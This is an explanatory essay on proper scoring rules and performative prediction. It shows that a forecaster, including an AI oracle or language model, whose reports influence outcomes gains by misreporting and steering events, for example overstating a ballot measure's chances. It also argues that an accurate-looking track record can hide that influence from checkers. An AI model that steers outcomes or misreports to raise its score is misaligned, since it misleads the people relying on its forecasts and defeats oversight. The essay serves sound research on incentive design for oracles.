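# Preferences over scores and preferences over world outcomes in scored forecasters

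## Reports, outcomes and scores

A scored forecaster is a person, organisation or machine that states a probability for an event and later receives a numerical score based on that probability and what happened. Weather services are the classic example, and entrants in forecasting tournaments are another. Meteorologists worked out much of the scoring method to check their own forecasts. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) reports that two public platforms score the probabilities their users post: Good Judgment Open uses a quadratic rule and Metaculus uses a logarithmic one.

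A large language model is also a scored forecaster, though an unusual one. During training, it assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of a text, and the training procedure adjusts the model to raise the logarithm of the probability it gave to the fragment that actually came next. This objective is the logarithmic scoring rule, as Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) point out in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. Engineers usually reverse the sign and call it a loss. Nobody pays the model for its score, and whether training produces anything that wants a high score is a separate question.

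### Scoring rules and honest reports

Suppose a town is about to vote on a ballot measure, and a forecaster publishes a probability that it will pass. The *report*, p, is the probability the forecaster states. The *outcome*, y, is 1 if the measure passes and 0 if it fails. A *scoring rule* S(p, y) gives a number to each pair of report and outcome. The quadratic rule, written so that higher is better, is

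S(p, y) = 1 - (p - y)^2.

A report of 0.7 scores 1 - 0.09 = 0.91 if the measure passes and 1 - 0.49 = 0.51 if it fails. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the rule in 1950 as a penalty, (p - y)^2, and many authors still call it the Brier score and count low values as good. The logarithmic rule is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, which is ln p if the measure passes and ln(1 - p) if it fails.

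The forecaster has to report before it knows y, so what it can compare is expected scores. If it believes that the measure will pass with probability q, a report of p has the expected score

q S(p, 1) + (1 - q) S(p, 0).

Take a forecaster who believes 0.7 and is wondering whether to sound more confident than that.

| Report | Quadratic score if the measure passes | Quadratic score if it fails | Expected quadratic score | Expected logarithmic score |
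|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.79 | -0.611 |
| 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.78 | -0.639 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.70 | minus infinity |

Under both rules, the honest report of 0.7 has the highest expected score. Raising the report to 0.8 lowers the expected score only slightly. Reporting certainty lowers it by 0.09 under the quadratic rule and to minus infinity under the logarithmic rule, because the forecaster believes there is a 30% chance of the outcome to which it assigned zero probability.

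A rule is *strictly proper* if it has this property for every possible belief, so that a forecaster without influence on the event expects the best score only by reporting its true belief. Rules that look plausible can fail to be strictly proper. If the score were 1 minus the absolute difference between p and y, the same forecaster would expect 0.58 from reporting 0.7 and 0.70 from reporting 1, so it would do best to report certainty. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) trace the general idea to the statistician I. J. Good in 1952 and the word "proper" to Winkler and Murphy in 1968.

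For the quadratic rule a little algebra shows why honesty wins. The expected score comes to

1 - q(1 - q) - (p - q)^2.

The middle term comes from the event's own uncertainty, and the last comes from misreporting and vanishes only at p = q. The statistician David Aldous uses the same split to explain why tournaments can rank their entrants. The uncertainty term is the same for everyone who forecasts the same questions, so in the long run differences in score depend only on how far each person's reports are from the true probabilities. This reasoning assumes that no entrant's report can change q.

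### A ranking of pairs

Hendrickson and Buehler (1971), in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasters*, describe the reward as depending on the report and the value observed later. Gneiting and Raftery note that Bayesian statisticians often call scores utilities. If the score is the forecaster's utility, the forecaster ranks pairs, each consisting of a report and an outcome. Two possible reports and two possible outcomes give four such pairs.

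| | Measure passes (y = 1) | Measure fails (y = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Report 0.3 | 0.51 | 0.91 |
| Report 0.7 | 0.91 | 0.51 |

The two best cells for the forecaster lie on a diagonal. It is equally happy to have reported 0.7 and seen the measure pass or to have reported 0.3 and seen it fail, and it prefers both of these to the other two cells. A campaigner for the measure has a preference over world outcomes. She prefers both cells in the left column to both cells in the right one and does not care what anybody forecast. Because the forecaster's preference is over scores, whether it prefers the measure to pass or fail depends on its report. If it reported 0.7, it scores 0.40 more if the measure passes, and that gap is its stake in the outcome.

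Strict properness does not guarantee the diagonal pattern, because it constrains what the forecaster reports but not which outcome it prefers. Suppose the forecaster's score gets a bonus of 1 whenever the measure passes. The left column becomes 1.51 and 1.91 and the right column stays at 0.91 and 0.51, so the forecaster now ranks the four cells much as the campaigner would, with every pass above every failure. Yet the new rule is still strictly proper. Waghmare and Ziegel class two rules as equivalent when they differ only by a positive multiplier and a term that depends on the outcome alone, because such a term doesn't affect which report is best. A forecaster who cannot influence the vote has the same chance of getting the bonus whatever it reports, so the bonus gives it no reason to be dishonest.

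### The assumption that the forecaster cannot affect the event

All of this assumes that neither the forecaster nor the person who pays the forecaster can influence the event. John McCarthy stated this in 1956 as the fourth assumption in a short article on the value of information. Waghmare and Ziegel credit that article with the first clear statement of properness as statisticians now understand it. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) draw attention to the assumption in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, and add that most later work on scoring rules also makes it, usually without saying so.

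McCarthy's original example makes the premise look harmless. Writing to the economist Martin Shubik, McCarthy (1981) recalled imagining a client who pays a weatherman according to the weatherman's probabilities and the weather that followed. The first problem was to get the weatherman to reveal what he really thought. The second was to get him to run the costly experiments that the client would have run in his place. McCarthy's solution to the second was, in effect, to sell the weatherman the client's business and add a fair side bet on the weather. On those terms the weatherman cares a good deal whether it rains, but this doesn't harm his forecasts because he cannot make it rain.

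A forecast can affect an election, and economists knew well before 1956 that forecasts can change what they predict. Oskar Morgenstern argued in his 1928 thesis that an economic forecast published with authority and reach would cause activity that altered what it forecast. He concluded that sound economic forecasting was impossible with the tools of theory and statistics alone. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, recount this argument and give the phenomenon its current name, performativity, meaning a causal influence of a prediction on its target. This influence can make a prediction more accurate or less accurate. When a recommendation system expects people to like a video, it displays the video prominently, so more people watch it. When a traffic service predicts an empty road, it sends drivers onto that road. Voter turnout is one of the stock examples in *Revisiting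 the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025).

In 1954, two years before McCarthy set aside the influence of forecasts on outcomes, Herbert Simon was analysing election forecasts that change votes, and Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani were analysing price forecasts that change prices. Work on scoring and work on forecasts that affect outcomes had little to do with each other for decades. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner remark that the economists' theory went unnoticed in statistics and machine learning, where the usual formulation assumes that a model's predictions do not affect the source of the data.

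### Forecasts that move what they forecast

Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which have no causal power, from public ones, which may. They asked whether a public prediction can still come true. This question can be stated using the *influence function* f(p), which is the probability the forecaster gives the event once it has reported p. For a private forecast, f is constant because the report doesn't affect the event. For a public forecast, f may vary with p. A report p* is a *fixed point* if f(p*) = p*, meaning that the report is accurate once made.

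Simon's argument that fixed points exist can be shown on a square, with the reported probability along the bottom and the resulting probability up the side. The influence function is a curve from the left edge to the right edge. If the curve has no jumps, it must meet the diagonal, where the two probabilities are equal. A forecast at any such point still equals the event's probability after it is published.

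The condition about jumps matters, as a stylised Covid-19 example from Boeken and colleagues shows. Policy makers impose social distancing if and only if the forecast probability of many infections exceeds one half, and distancing always works. If the forecaster reports 0.6, policy makers impose distancing and the true probability drops to 0. If the forecaster reports 0.4, they don't, and it rises to 1. The forecaster therefore cannot publish a correct probability.

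There can also be several fixed points. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a newspaper whose AI publishes the probability of a run on a bank, which readers use to decide whether to withdraw their money. In their example, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 would each be accurate once published. A forecaster who only wants to be right could pick any of them, but the choice between 0.1 and 0.9 matters a lot to the bank's depositors. Predictions that turn out to be accurate may also have little explanatory value. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* constructs cases in which predictions exactly match the outcomes they help bring about but explain none of the variation in them.

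The ballot measure is simpler than any of these. Assume that some voters follow the forecast, so that a more confident report draws a few more of them to the winning side, and assume that the effect is a straight line with its fixed point at 0.7:

f(p) = 0.7 + a(p - 0.7).

The slope a is the forecaster's *influence*: how much the measure's probability of passing rises per unit rise in the report. If a is 0, the report doesn't affect voters, and the measure has a 70% chance of passing regardless. If a is, for example, 0.2, a report of 0.9 raises the chance to 0.74 and a report of 0.3 lowers it to 0.62, so the reports are off by 0.16 and 0.32. A report of 0.7 leaves the chance at 0.7 and is therefore accurate. It is the only accurate report as long as a is below 1. If a were 1, the chance would equal whatever the forecaster reported, so every report would be accurate.

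The straight line is a convenient assumption, and real electorates need not follow it. Oesterheld and colleagues use the same line in their simulations of two-outcome forecasts, with slopes from 0 to 1. Chan (2022) also uses it in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, where it is called drift. Chan interprets the constant as the event's probability before anyone forecast it, which the report then pulls towards itself. But Chan also models the opposite case. Supporters of a candidate whom forecasters call a near-certain winner may stay at home, making the result closer than it would have been. The ballot example leaves out this possibility, so a reader applying it to a real vote would first need to know whether forecasts move voters towards the predicted result or away from it.

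Once f slopes, the phrase "true belief" in the definition of strict properness no longer picks out a single number. The forecaster has one belief about the measure if it reports 0.3 and another if it reports 0.9. Oesterheld and colleagues take the fixed point as the standard of honesty instead, on the ground that people can rely on a report that is accurate once they have read it. The expected score changes as well. It is now

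f(p) S(p, 1) + (1 - f(p)) S(p, 0),

and the report appears in it twice, once in the scores and once in the probabilities that weight them. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner make the matching observation about machine-learning models whose use changes the data, and conclude that such a model has two ways to be good at prediction. It can fit the world as it stands, or it can move the world to where prediction is easier. A strictly proper rule closes off every dishonest route to a better score when only the first way is open; with the second open as well, both Chan and Oesterheld and colleagues find that the best-scoring report is in general no longer the honest one.

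This flaw has practical consequences for anyone who has to judge a forecaster. One proposal for building safe AI is the "oracle", a system that only makes predictions and pursues no goals of its own. Oesterheld and colleagues study scoring rules partly because they could serve as an oracle's objective. A forecaster that can't influence voters may be glad to see the measure pass because that improves its score, but this has no effect on the vote. A forecaster whose reports reach voters may affect the result, even if it is rewarded only by its score. Whether wanting a high score then amounts to wanting the measure to pass or fail depends on how far the report moves the vote and how much of the voters' attention it has to share with other forecasts. It also depends on what else the forecaster gains or loses by the result, and on whether it takes its own influence into account when deciding what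 to report.

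## What a score says about outcomes

The first step in finding out whether a forecaster favours an outcome is to write its score as a formula. We can then calculate whether the forecaster, given its report, scores better if the measure passes or fails. We can also calculate whether an honest forecaster expects a better score when the measure has a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of passing. These calculations don't predict what the forecaster will do, because a forecaster can gain from an outcome without being able to bring it about.

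### The stake in the outcome

Once the forecaster has reported, only the outcome can still affect its score. Its stake in the outcome, the amount it gains if the event occurs, was 0.40 after a report of 0.7. For any report p it is

g(p) = S(p, 1) - S(p, 0).

For the quadratic rule, the stake is (1 - (1 - p)^2) - (1 - p^2), which simplifies to 2p - 1. A report of 0.5 gives no stake, since the forecaster scores 0.75 either way. Below 0.5 the stake is negative, so a forecaster who reported 0.3 scores higher if the measure fails. For the logarithmic rule, the stake is ln(p/(1 - p)). It has the same sign as the quadratic stake, but its size grows without limit as the report approaches 0 or 1, while the quadratic stake stays between -1 and 1.

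A bonus for one outcome shifts the stake by the same amount at every report.

| Report | Stake, quadratic rule | Stake with a bonus of 1 if the measure passes | Stake with a bonus of 1 if it fails | Stake, logarithmic rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | -0.8 | 0.2 | -1.8 | -2.20 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.0 | -1.0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.4 | -0.6 | 0.85 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.8 | -0.2 | 2.20 |

The stake rises with the report in every column. This is true of all strictly proper rules because, as Gneiting and Raftery show, a higher report always raises the score if the event occurs and lowers it if it doesn't. However, strict properness does not determine whether the stake is positive or negative. With a bonus for failure, a forecaster who reports 0.9 still scores 0.2 higher if the measure fails.

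### Honest reports in different worlds

Suppose the forecaster always reports the event's true probability. Let S(p, q) be the expected score of a report of p when the event has probability q, and let G(p) = S(p, p) be the expected score of an honest report. For the quadratic rule, G(p) = 1 - p(1 - p). This is 0.91 when the event has a 10% or 90% chance, 0.75 when it has a 50% chance, and 1 when the outcome is certain.

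G and g together determine the whole rule. For a given report, the expected score is

S(p, q) = q S(p, 1) + (1 - q) S(p, 0) = S(p, 0) + q g(p).

As q varies this traces a straight line with slope g(p), and at q = p the height of the line is G(p). The same line is therefore

S(p, q) = G(p) + g(p)(q - p).

This is the two-outcome version of Gneiting and Raftery's general form for proper scoring rules. They prove that a rule is strictly proper exactly when G is strictly convex, meaning its graph curves upwards with no straight stretches.

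On a graph of expected score against the event's probability, each possible report is a straight line, and G is a curve that touches each line at one point and lies above it everywhere else. A forecaster who believes q and wants the highest expected score gets it by reporting q, because the line for that report touches G at q and every other line is below G there. If the forecaster believes 0.7 but reports 0.8, the expected score is 0.01 lower than for the honest report. Because each line touches G without crossing it, the stake g(p) is the slope of G at p.

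The curvature of the expected score distinguishes a forecaster from a campaigner. If passing is worth 1 to the campaigner and failure is worth 0, she values a world by the measure's chance of passing, and the graph of that value is a straight line. The graph is straight for anyone who maximises expected value and cares only about outcomes, whereas a strictly proper rule always gives a curve. Under the quadratic rule, the forecaster expects a score of 1 if the measure is certain to pass or certain to fail, but only 0.75 if a coin toss decides. Someone who cared only about outcomes and was indifferent between passing and failure would also be indifferent to the coin toss, but the forecaster prefers either certainty because it makes the vote easier to predict.

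### Terms that depend only on the outcome

A bonus for passing leaves the quadratic rule strictly proper, and a short proof extends this to any amount h(y) that depends on the outcome alone. With h added, a forecaster who believes q and reports p has the expected score

q(S(p, 1) + h(1)) + (1 - q)(S(p, 0) + h(0))

= S(p, q) + q h(1) + (1 - q) h(0).

The added terms do not contain p, so the best report is the same with or without h. The proof assumes that the forecaster has no influence, meaning that q stays the same whatever it reports.

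Statisticians usually take this result to mean that they can ignore h. *The geometry of proper scoring rules* notes that adding h shifts the expected score of an honest report by the expected value of h, but adds, "For most purposes we do not need to distinguish between equivalent problems." Finding out which outcomes a forecaster favours does require the distinction. Adding h raises the stake by h(1) - h(0) at every report and adds a straight line to G, which tilts the curve without changing how much it bends.

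The forecaster's behaviour doesn't determine a ranking of outcomes. An observer who knew all its beliefs and saw all its reports still couldn't tell whether it received a bonus each time a measure passed.

How hard the forecaster works doesn't reveal whether it prefers one outcome either. Suppose it believes 0.5 and can commission a poll that will move its belief to 0.9 or 0.1, with equal chances. Under the quadratic rule, the poll raises its expected score from 0.75 to 0.91, a gain of 0.16. With a bonus of 1 for passing, its expected score is 1.25 before the poll and either 1.81 or 1.01 afterwards. Those average 1.41, so the gain is again 0.16, and the forecaster has the same incentive to commission the poll in both cases.

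The argument depends on the forecaster maximising its expected score. A risk-averse forecaster that would receive a large bonus if the measure passed might insure itself by reporting slightly too low a probability of passage, so that it scores more if the measure fails and it loses the bonus. Its reports would then reveal the bonus.

### Two forecasts that would both come true

The bonus starts to matter once the forecaster can choose between worlds. In the ballot example, only a report of 0.7 is accurate, so an honest forecaster has no choice to make. In a more impressionable town, publishing 0.1 would give the measure a 10% chance of passing, and publishing 0.9 would give it a 90% chance. Either forecast would be accurate once published. The table gives the forecaster's expected score in each world, with an even-chance world for comparison.

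| Rule | 10% world | 50% world | 90% world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| Quadratic, plus 1 if the measure passes | 1.01 | 1.25 | 1.81 |
| Quadratic, plus 1 if the measure fails | 1.81 | 1.25 | 1.01 |

Under the plain quadratic rule, the forecaster is indifferent between publishing 0.9 and publishing 0.1. A bonus for passing makes it prefer 0.9 by 0.80, and a bonus for failure makes it prefer 0.1 by the same margin. Either forecast is accurate, so anyone checking its record would find nothing wrong.

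In a town where forecasts have no effect, all three rules favor the same report for any given belief, so three forecasters, one under each rule, could build up identical records. Those records would not show that, in the town where forecasts do have an effect, one forecaster would work for the measure, another would work against it, and the third would not care.

Outcome-only terms can enter a score without anyone intending to favour an outcome. Organisers often want to know how much a forecaster improves on a simple baseline, and atmospheric scientists use skill scores to measure this. As Gneiting and Raftery describe it, the standard formula subtracts the average score of a reference forecast, typically one based on historical frequencies, then divides by the gap between a perfect forecast's score and the reference's. They warn that the result is generally improper. The subtraction alone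 preserves the incentive to report honestly. If the reference forecast r is fixed in advance, its score depends only on what happens, so subtracting it is another choice of h.

Scoring improvement over a baseline does, however, give the forecaster a new ranking of worlds. With the quadratic rule, the expected improvement from an honest report of p over a baseline of r is (p - r)^2, and the stake is 2(p - r). Suppose that 30% of past measures passed and the organisers take 0.3 as the baseline. In the impressionable town, publishing 0.9 earns an expected 0.36 and publishing 0.1 earns an expected 0.04. The forecaster therefore has a reason to get the measure passed, even though the organisers only wanted to assess skill.

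### Which accurate forecasts score best

The shape of G determines which of several fixed points scores best. If the stake at a fixed point is zero or positive, every higher fixed point scores better, because G lies above its tangent line and the tangent is level or rising. Likewise, if the stake is zero or negative, every lower fixed point scores better. A fixed point between two others can therefore never be the best.

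Oesterheld and colleagues prove a more general version that covers events with many possible outcomes: a fixed point that is a weighted average of other fixed points never scores highest. Their bank-run example has fixed points at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Under the quadratic rule these score 0.91, 0.76 and 0.91, so a newspaper's AI choosing among accurate forecasts would never publish 0.6. No other strictly proper rule would make 0.6 the best choice either. The preference for extremes also persists under the rules they design to keep reports close to accurate when there are two outcomes.

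A scoring rule is symmetric if swapping the labels "pass" and "fail" leaves every score unchanged, as it does under the quadratic and logarithmic rules. For such a rule, G is symmetric around 0.5 and lowest there, so of any two accurate forecasts, the one further from 0.5 scores better. The forecaster therefore favours predictable worlds, whichever outcome makes them predictable. In the bank example, it is indifferent between a bank that is probably safe and one that will probably collapse. Oesterheld and colleagues regard this kind of incentive as undesirable even when predictions are approximately accurate. Boeken and colleagues note that a correct forecast need not go with a desirable outcome, so accuracy does not remove the problem. A bonus of only 0.01 for a bank run would end the forecaster's indifference, making 0.9 the better forecast by 0.008.

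An asymmetric rule can favour one outcome at every probability. The curve G(p) = p^2 is strictly convex, so it yields a strictly proper rule, and it rises from p = 0 to p = 1. A forecaster under that rule therefore always does best at the highest fixed point available, while one under the rule from (1 - p)^2 does best at the lowest. Both rules are close to the ordinary quadratic score. The rule from G(p) = p^2 gives 2p - p^2 if the event occurs and -p^2 if it does not, which is the quadratic penalty -(p - y)^2 with a bonus of 1 for the event. Rule designers may also have good reasons for choosing an asymmetric rule. Gneiting and Raftery cite Robert Winkler, who argued that symmetric rules don't always reward skill appropriately.

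These comparisons cover accurate forecasts only. A forecaster willing to publish an inaccurate one can often do better still.

### A language model that picks its own answer

AI developers have already had to deal with this problem, in a setting where the forecaster plainly does influence the event. The usual way to train a language model to reason is to reward it with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This encourages confident guessing, because a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to give both an answer and a numerical confidence in it. The event being forecast is "this answer is correct", and the reward is

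y - (p - y)^2,

where p is the stated confidence. This is the rule with G(p) = p^2. The model influences the event by choosing which answer to give. Its stated confidence has no effect on whether the answer is right, so it still does best to report that confidence honestly.

Without the bonus for correctness, the reward would be only the quadratic penalty. An answer with a 60% chance of being right, given with 60% confidence, would earn -0.24 on average. A deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence would earn 0, the highest possible reward. Damani and colleagues raise this worry and prove that the bonus removes it. With the bonus, the 60% answer earns 0.36 on average, the deliberately wrong one still earns 0, and an answer more likely to be right always earns more. The bonus would not change a weather forecaster's behaviour, but here it determines whether the reward favours right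 or wrong answers.

Under the logarithmic rule, the same bonus does not ensure that a likelier answer always earns more. An answer honestly labelled 60% would earn about -0.07 on average, less than the 0 for a deliberately wrong one, and the wrong answer would earn more until the chance of being right reached about 65%. To prevent this, the bonus has to be at least as large as the most the model could otherwise gain from being wrong, which is the size of its stake at its most negative. That gain is at most 1 under the quadratic rule, so a bonus of 1 is enough, but it has no limit under the logarithmic rule, so no bonus is large enough. Damani and colleagues therefore state their general result for rules whose stake is bounded.

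In their main experiment, they trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 20,000 questions that require combining several facts, with some of the evidence removed. Its accuracy was 62.1%, compared with 63.0% for a model trained on correctness alone. The average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy was 0.03, compared with 0.37 for the model trained on correctness alone. These results fit the theorem, but it concerns what earns the most reward, which training may not find. *RL-ARC* (2026) also trains models on correctness minus the quadratic penalty.

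### Wanting the event after reporting 0.9

Under the quadratic rule, a forecaster who has reported a probability of 0.9 will score 0.99 if the event occurs and 0.19 if it doesn't. Someone may object that this forecaster obviously wants the event to happen, and a human forecaster may well hope that it does.

The gain is real, but a report of 0.9 alone doesn't show it, because a forecaster that gets a bonus of 1 when the event doesn't occur would also report 0.9. That forecaster scores 0.99 if the event occurs and 1.19 if it doesn't, so it should prefer that the event not occur. We can tell the two forecasters apart only by looking at the formula for the score.

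Even when the formula is known and the stake is clearly 0.8, a forecaster without influence never faces a choice in which the stake matters, because the event is equally likely whatever it does. If wanting an outcome means being disposed to bring it about, the forecaster's conduct gives no evidence that it wants the event. If hoping for an outcome is already a kind of wanting, the forecaster does want the event, but we should not expect this to predict anything it will do.

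That changes once the forecaster can affect the event. Suppose it has reported 0.9 and then finds a way to raise the measure's chance of passing by 5 percentage points. Under the plain quadratic rule, this would raise its expected score by 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04, so it will go ahead unless the effort outweighs that gain. Under the rule with a bonus for failure, the same action would lower its expected score by 0.01, and it would do better to make the measure less likely to pass.

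## How much the report moves the outcome

If voters read the forecast, a forecaster with a stake in the ballot measure can act on that stake by changing the forecast. How much it gains depends on the influence function f(p). A reader who can estimate the slope of f can work out which report scores best, how inaccurate that report is and how far it shifts the vote.

### Accuracy and steering

A forecaster that allows for its own influence looks for the report with the highest S(p, f(p)), which is the expected score after the report has had its effect. Oesterheld and colleagues call this the *performatively optimal report*. Each report still has its straight line, S(p, q) = G(p) + g(p)(q - p), but q is now f(p), so

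S(p, f(p)) = G(p) + g(p)(f(p) - p).

Unless the best report is 0 or 1, the derivative of this expression is zero there. The slope of G is g, so differentiating gives

g(p) + g'(p)(f(p) - p) + g(p)(f'(p) - 1).

The lone g(p) at the start cancels against the -g(p) at the end, which leaves

g'(p)(f(p) - p) + f'(p)g(p).

The term g'(p)(f(p) - p) pulls the report towards accuracy. Under the quadratic and logarithmic rules, g'(p) is always positive because the stake rises with the report. The term is therefore positive when the report is below the event's probability, so the forecaster gains by raising the report, and negative when the report is above it, so the forecaster gains by lowering the report. The term is zero when the report is accurate.

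The term f'(p)g(p), the influence multiplied by the stake, pulls the report towards the world that scores better. It creates the incentive for *steering*, which means choosing a report partly for its effect on the outcome. If the forecaster has no influence, f'(p) is 0, so the term is also 0, however large the stake.

Setting the sum of the two terms to zero and rearranging gives the size of the *misreport*, the gap between the report and the event's probability once the report is out:

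p - f(p) = f'(p)g(p)/g'(p).

Under the quadratic rule, with g(p) = 2p - 1 and a constant slope a, the right-hand side is a(p - 1/2). A forecaster with positive influence therefore overstates the probability of likely events and understates the probability of unlikely ones.

The formula also shows why honest reporting is not optimal even when the report influences the outcome only slightly. The accuracy term is zero at an accurate report, so a very small departure loses almost no accuracy, while the steering term is already nonzero. The forecaster therefore gains by moving away from the accurate report, but each further step loses more accuracy, until the two terms balance.

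The two terms correspond to what Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning and steering, two ways of predicting well. In the ballot example, suppose the influence is 0.2 and the forecaster raises its report from 0.7 to 0.767. If the measure's chance had stayed at 70%, the forecaster would have lost 0.0044 of expected score. But the chance rises by 0.0133, and the stake at a report of 0.767 is 0.533, so steering adds 0.0071. The forecaster's expected score therefore rises by 0.0027.

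### The ballot measure at different levels of influence

With f(p) = 0.7 + a(p - 0.7) and the quadratic rule, the left-hand side of the misreport formula is (1 - a)(p - 0.7) and the right-hand side is a(p - 0.5). Solving for p gives

p = 0.7 + 0.2a/(1 - 2a),

as long as the answer doesn't exceed 1. Chan derives the same expression in a slightly more general form, for a forecaster who also risks an audit. The solution reaches 1 when a is 0.375, and from there until a reaches 1 the best report is certainty.

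| Influence a | Best report | Measure's chance after that report | Misreport | Shift in the measure's chance | Gain over reporting 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.702 | 0.700 | 0.002 | 0.00002 | 0.000004 |
| 0.1 | 0.725 | 0.7025 | 0.0225 | 0.0025 | 0.0005 |
| 0.2 | 0.767 | 0.713 | 0.053 | 0.013 | 0.0027 |
| 0.3 | 0.85 | 0.745 | 0.105 | 0.045 | 0.009 |
| 0.375 | 1 | 0.8125 | 0.1875 | 0.1125 | 0.0225 |
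| 0.5 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.18 |

For small a, the misreport is about 0.2a and the shift in the measure's chance of passing is about 0.2a^2. The shift depends on the square of a because the forecaster's influence determines both how far it moves its report and how much of that movement reaches the vote. When a is 0.1, the misreport is noticeable, but the shift is only a ninth as large, so the forecaster barely affects the result.

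A checker sees only whether each measure passed, so noticing a misreport takes many measures. The checker would need about 1,650 similar measures to distinguish a misreport of 0.0225 from chance at two standard errors, and about 70 for the misreport of 0.105 at a = 0.3.

The gain in score also shrinks with the square of a. At a = 0.01 it is four millionths of a point, and almost any other consideration would outweigh it, even rounding. If the forecaster may publish only whole percentages, 0.70 remains its best report until a reaches about 0.024. A forecaster with very little influence therefore has very little practical reason to misreport, although in principle any influence, however small, lets it gain by doing so.

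The pattern reverses at the other end of the table, where the report has reached 1 and can't rise further, but the event's probability keeps moving towards it. As a rises from 0.375 to 0.9, the misreport falls from 0.1875 to 0.03 and the shift in the measure's chance rises from 0.1125 to 0.27. The forecaster in the last row reports certainty about measures that pass 97% of the time. This is a better record than the fourth-row forecaster's, but the last-row forecaster has also added 27 percentage points to the measure's chance. A good record is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster doesn't influence events.

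The direction in which the forecaster steers the outcome depends on the fixed point. If the only accurate report were 0.3 instead of 0.7, the table would be its mirror image, with best reports of 0.275 at a = 0.1 and 0.15 at a = 0.3, and the forecaster would be working against the measure. If the only accurate report were 0.5, the stake there would be zero and the honest report would be best for any a below one half. For a above one half, the derivative at 0.5 is still zero, but 0.5 is now the worst possible report, and the forecaster does best by reporting 0 or 1.

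### Why accurate reports are rarely optimal

The ballot example uses one scoring rule and one straight line, but Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the problem doesn't depend on either choice. They first show that, for every strictly proper scoring rule and every fixed point strictly between 0 and 1, they can construct an influence function that has only that fixed point and a slope below 1, yet under which some other report scores better than the fixed point.

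The construction starts from an influence of 1, where every report is accurate. Because G is strictly convex, some other report scores better than the chosen one. Oesterheld and colleagues then tilt the line slightly, so that only the chosen report is still accurate. This changes the other report's expected score only slightly, so it still scores better than the chosen one. In the last row of the ballot table, for example, a is 0.9 and only a report of 0.7 is accurate, but its expected score is 0.79, while a report of 1 has an expected score of 0.97.

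The first result shows only that every rule has bad cases. A second theorem shows that these cases are typical. If we draw the influence function at random from a family of smooth curves, so that its height and slope at any point are not concentrated on particular values, then with probability 1 no report strictly between 0 and 1 is both accurate and optimal.

At an accurate report, the accuracy term in the derivative is zero, so the report can be optimal only if f'(p)g(p) is also zero. This requires either the slope f'(p) or the stake g(p) to be zero. Under the quadratic rule, the stake is zero only at 0.5, and a randomly drawn curve has zero probability of crossing the diagonal at exactly that point.

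This theorem concerns exact equality, so even a misreport of one part in a million counts as dishonest. Its assumption about random curves also excludes the most common kind of forecaster, whose report has no effect on the outcome and whose curve therefore has a slope of exactly zero everywhere. Zero slope is the natural assumption for weather forecasts and private predictions. The theorem shows only that we can't expect a forecaster with some influence to be perfectly honest by luck.

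### How large the misreport can be

In the two-outcome case, the misreport formula limits how wrong the forecast can be. The misreport can't be larger than the steepest slope of f times the largest value of |g(p)|/g'(p). The same limit holds when the best report is 0 or 1, because the forecaster would move its report further in that direction if it could.

For the quadratic rule, |g(p)|/g'(p) is the distance of the report from 0.5, which is at most 0.5, so the misreport is at most a/2. For the logarithmic rule, the ratio is p(1 - p) times the size of ln(p/(1 - p)), which peaks at about 0.22 when the report is near 0.82 or 0.18. The misreport is therefore at most about 0.22a, less than half the quadratic limit. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a version for any number of outcomes, in which the misreport is at most the influence times the size of the stakes, divided by a measure of how sharply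 G curves. They use this result to design special rules, because modest stakes and a sharply curved G lower the limit on misreporting.

The ballot measure reaches the quadratic limit exactly at a = 0.375, where the misreport is 0.1875. Weaker influence can also mislead readers if the fixed point is near certainty. With a = 0.1 and a fixed point of about 0.944, the best report is 1 and the event has a 95% chance. The misreport is only 0.05, but someone who took the report literally would miss the 1-in-20 chance that the event doesn't happen.

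The logarithmic rule avoids that failure because its infinite penalty for misplaced certainty keeps the forecaster from reporting 1. In the ballot example, the forecaster's best report at a = 0.2 is about 0.752, compared with 0.767 under the quadratic rule. At a = 0.5 it is about 0.90, compared with 1 under the quadratic rule. Oesterheld and colleagues add that even under the logarithmic rule, errors near 0 and 1 can remain large when measured in odds. The difference between 0.01 and 0.001, though small on a probability scale, matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to insure against a disaster.

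A forecaster's report can be far from the fixed point even when the misreport is small. When the slope is below 1, this distance is also limited, to a/(2(1 - a)) under the quadratic rule, but the limit grows quickly as a approaches 1 and soon allows any report. Oesterheld and colleagues illustrate this with a function that starts near 0, rises with a slope of 0.97 until it reaches 0.8, and then stays flat. The only accurate report is 0.8, and its expected score under the quadratic rule is 0.84. If the forecaster reports 0 instead, the event's probability falls to 2.4% and the expected score rises to 0.976. A forecaster maximizing its expected quadratic score would therefore make a probable event very improbable, while its report differed from the resulting probability by only 0.024.

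### Simulated forecasters

Oesterheld and colleagues simulated forecasters who maximise the quadratic score to see how large the errors might be in less hand-picked cases. For events with two outcomes, they varied the slope from 0 to 1 and tried every position of the fixed point. The worst misreport they found equalled the theoretical limit for slopes up to 0.5. It declined beyond 0.5, for the same reason as in the lower rows of the ballot table.

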